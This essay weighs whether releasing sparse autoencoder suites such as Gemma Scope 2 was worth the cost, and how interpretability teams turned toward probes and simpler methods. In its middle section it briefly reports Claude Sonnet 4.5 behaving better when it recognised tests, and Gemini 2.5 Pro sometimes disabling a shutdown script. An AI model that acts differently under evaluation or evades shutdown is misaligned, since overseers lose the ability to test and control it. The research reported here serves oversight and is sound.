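Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind justified the first Gemma Scope in 2024 by arguing that the cost of training SAEs limited research outside industry. They hoped the release would make more ambitious work easier. By March 2025 the team was asking whether SAEs were better than the alternatives, and its view of them was much less favourable.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that SAEs might recover the true set of concepts inside a model, but they now thought that SAEs were far from doing so and doubted that such a set exists. They thought an imperfect tool could still be worth having if it helped people find out, for example, whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. But they reasoned that a tool with that much promise should already do something useful that other methods couldn't. They tested this on detecting harmful requests,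 a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and an ordinary probe did better than the SAEs.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough to change direction. But other groups had meanwhile reported poor results with SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). SAEs had succeeded in fair comparisons mostly on narrow problems, with concepts as simple as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be this hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

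The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, because the hope of a transformation had been the best reason for such a large investment. They added that even several successes might not justify the costs of training and research. The team turned to other work, including comparing models before and after a change and studying models that other researchers had trained to deceive.

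Smith and colleagues kept dictionaries as one tool among several and said they might return to them if somebody solved the main problems. They also suggested seeking much cheaper ways to train SAEs, even at some loss of quality. Cheaper training would do little for the break-even number, but SAEs would compare better with probes because each useful discovery would have less cost to cover.

Marks objected to part of this reasoning, arguing that a probe restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary one even if the dictionary were perfect, so the harmful-request test is weak evidence of how good the dictionary is. Marks thought many of the failures should instead lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that the decision had rested on all the evidence together, and that a large gap between SAEs and probes was still a bad sign. This seems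 right for deciding what to fund, because a manager who wants to detect harmful requests doesn't need to know whether the fault lies in the dictionary or in the idea of using one.

Marks also thought that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody had anticipated, and that more comes from cases where people know what is wrong but can't collect examples that isolate it. In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. They did this without any labelled data about gender. Not needing such labels would give dictionaries a second advantage over probes. The example has weakened since, because simply deleting gendered words also did well on the task. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to put a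 lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting data.

### The pragmatic case

Around the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team set out a broader policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The essay recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, choosing a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. Researchers would try prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning before any method that needs a new dictionary.

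As part of its argument, the team criticizes its own record. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress by how well they traded sparsity against reconstruction error. In hindsight, it could not say what a somewhat lower error meant for anyone using the dictionary. It felt that in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs would make activations interpretable. The team learned much more from the work on practical tasks.

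In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from 1 December, Nanda (2025) used an Anthropic example that also appears in the essay. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not beat this simple steering method, although people had worked on them for years partly to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

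In another example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team didn't need a sparse autoencoder or access to the model's activations for this investigation.

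Both examples support trying simple methods first, but in both, researchers already knew what they were looking for. According to the essay, SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery and revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a name, though this work mattered more as evidence for the method than for what it taught about hallucination. The essay argues that SAEs nevertheless did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

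By then, Nanda had said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

### Why the larger suite came out anyway

Less than three weeks after that talk, the same team released Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the announcement that it had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but hoped the suite would still be useful to the community.

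A team can reasonably stop trying to improve SAEs and still supply them to people who use them, because once somebody has paid for a dictionary, a researcher has to weigh only m against the value of the answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point about circuit tracing, recommending attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders. Timing may also have influenced the decision. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, so the team had probably incurred much of the cost before it published its new policy, though not before it changed its priorities in March.

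In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for spending the money. Many researchers had recently used SAEs to study how models work and to trace circuits, and the team was encouraged by the quality of the open research that the first suite had made possible.

In the public announcement, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team credits the first suite with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secret knowledge in models, and on training safer models. This is evidence that researchers used the suite, but simpler methods beat dictionaries at finding secret knowledge, and a probe could probably have answered the main question in the hallucination study. The announcement contains no estimate of how many of these projects needed a dictionary, or how many users would make the second suite worth its cost.

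For Gemma Scope 2, the training compute estimated earlier and a month of storage would cost about $1.4 million to $2.9 million. Training a residual-stream dictionary with 262K latents for every layer of the 27B model would cost one project about $38,000 to $76,000. The suite would recover its cost if about 38 projects used it instead of training these dictionaries themselves, though the true number is higher because the compute estimate leaves out most of the suite. A larger model increases both the cost of the suite and the amount each ambitious user saves.

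### Dictionaries for the developer's own use

Alibaba gave a different reason for its suite, which it presents as a tool for using latents to build better models. *Qwen-Scope* argues that researchers usually stop after finding and labeling latents.

This changes what counts as F. If a developer would have trained the dictionaries for its own work anyway, publishing them adds only the cost of preparing files, writing documentation and perhaps helping competitors. Even a few outside users could cover that cost. Goodfire was in a similar position because it already used its dictionaries in a product.

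Alibaba's benchmark experiment shows how internal use might save money. To test directly whether a small sample of questions ranks models as well as the full benchmark, a developer has to run every model on every question, which takes 26,000 runs for 26 model checkpoints and 1,000 questions. Recording which latents fire takes one run per question, or 1,000. A company that tests models every week could soon recover the cost of a few dictionaries, but *Qwen-Scope* contains no figures for money saved.

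Anthropic has also kept working on dictionaries. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), its June collection of early results, researchers in its fellowship programme call SAEs "a valuable tool" and present a new variant. The main developers therefore disagree more about how much time a research team should spend on dictionaries than about whether they are useful.

### Replies from those who want to go further

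Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too early. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues for trying to understand neural networks completely. Gao led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary but was expressing a personal view. Gao compares today's tests of a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger can show a programmer many wrong assumptions at once, and a full account of a model's workings might do the same. Gao also expects that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works now.

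The argument gives only limited support to public suites, because Gao's preferred method doesn't use the published dictionaries. It trains new models with very few connections, so that researchers can explain a simple behaviour with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. A 2022 analysis of a similarly simple behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao does list Anthropic's circuit tracing as a promising approach that gives up some rigour to work on the largest models.

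Gao admits that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of understanding devised so far, but thinks this leaves a lot of room for measurable progress. A critic in the comments replied that no person could hold all the detail of a modern model in mind, and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* defends SAEs more directly and calls the retreat from them an overcorrection. Its author thinks they are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a model uses, although they had not helped with the author's own research on small networks. SAEs still miss about a fifth of the variance in activations. Error nodes show researchers when the missing part matters, which helps in circuit tracing, but a user who only searches for a latent gets no such warning.

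One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more generally to judging research by its expected return, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories. The essay accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should do it, but argues that the field already does more of it than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it.

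### Benefits and costs without a price

Neither calculation includes the people who learned to do research with the free dictionaries. The probing study, with Kantamneni and Engels as joint first authors, came out of Nanda's mentoring stream at MATS. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say the project taught them the importance of strong baselines, a lesson that is useful whatever happens to SAEs. But they would probably have learned something valuable on another project too, so only the additional value of what they learned on this one counts as a return on the suites.

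Independent checking is easier to credit to the releases. Outsiders could test Gemma Scope on 113 datasets and measure absorption in roughly 260 dictionaries because Google had published the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the GPT-4 dictionary. The absorption study also led Google to change how it trained its next suite. Kantamneni and colleagues could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks, but their results gave developers a good reason to demand harder tests before spending more.

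A negative result like this can be very valuable. If 20 researchers left an unproductive line of work half a year earlier because of it, that would save $1.1 million of their time, at $55,000 each (the figure from Nanda's grant). This is within the range estimated for Gemma Scope's compute and storage. But if some of the 20 had taken up dictionaries only because they were free, part of the saving is time they would not have spent on dictionaries without the release.

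The formulas also leave out that cost. Free weights, dashboards and tutorials make a dictionary project easy to start, even when a labelled dataset and a probe would give a better answer. If 20 people each spend half a year on such projects, the loss is again $1.1 million. These projects could even count as a benefit in the savings formula if the researchers said they would otherwise have trained their own dictionaries.

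It is hard to say how often this happened. The concentration of work on Gemma 2 2B suggests that free tools influence what people study. However, the enthusiasm for SAEs began in 2023, before any of the large suites were released, though the suites may have prolonged it. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* attributes much of the enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. In a comment on Google DeepMind's essay, a long-standing critic of the field blamed excessive deference to its leading figures.

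Building Gemma Scope also took time that its developers could have spent on probes, which the team later found surprisingly effective at detecting harmful requests. A salary estimate includes what Google paid these researchers, but not the value of other work they might have done. Shared software costs less to support. Nanda's Manifund page lists a $6,800 grant for SAELens and other Decode Research projects. A commenter who fully funded one of Decode's requests on the site described the group as valuable infrastructure for the whole interpretability community.
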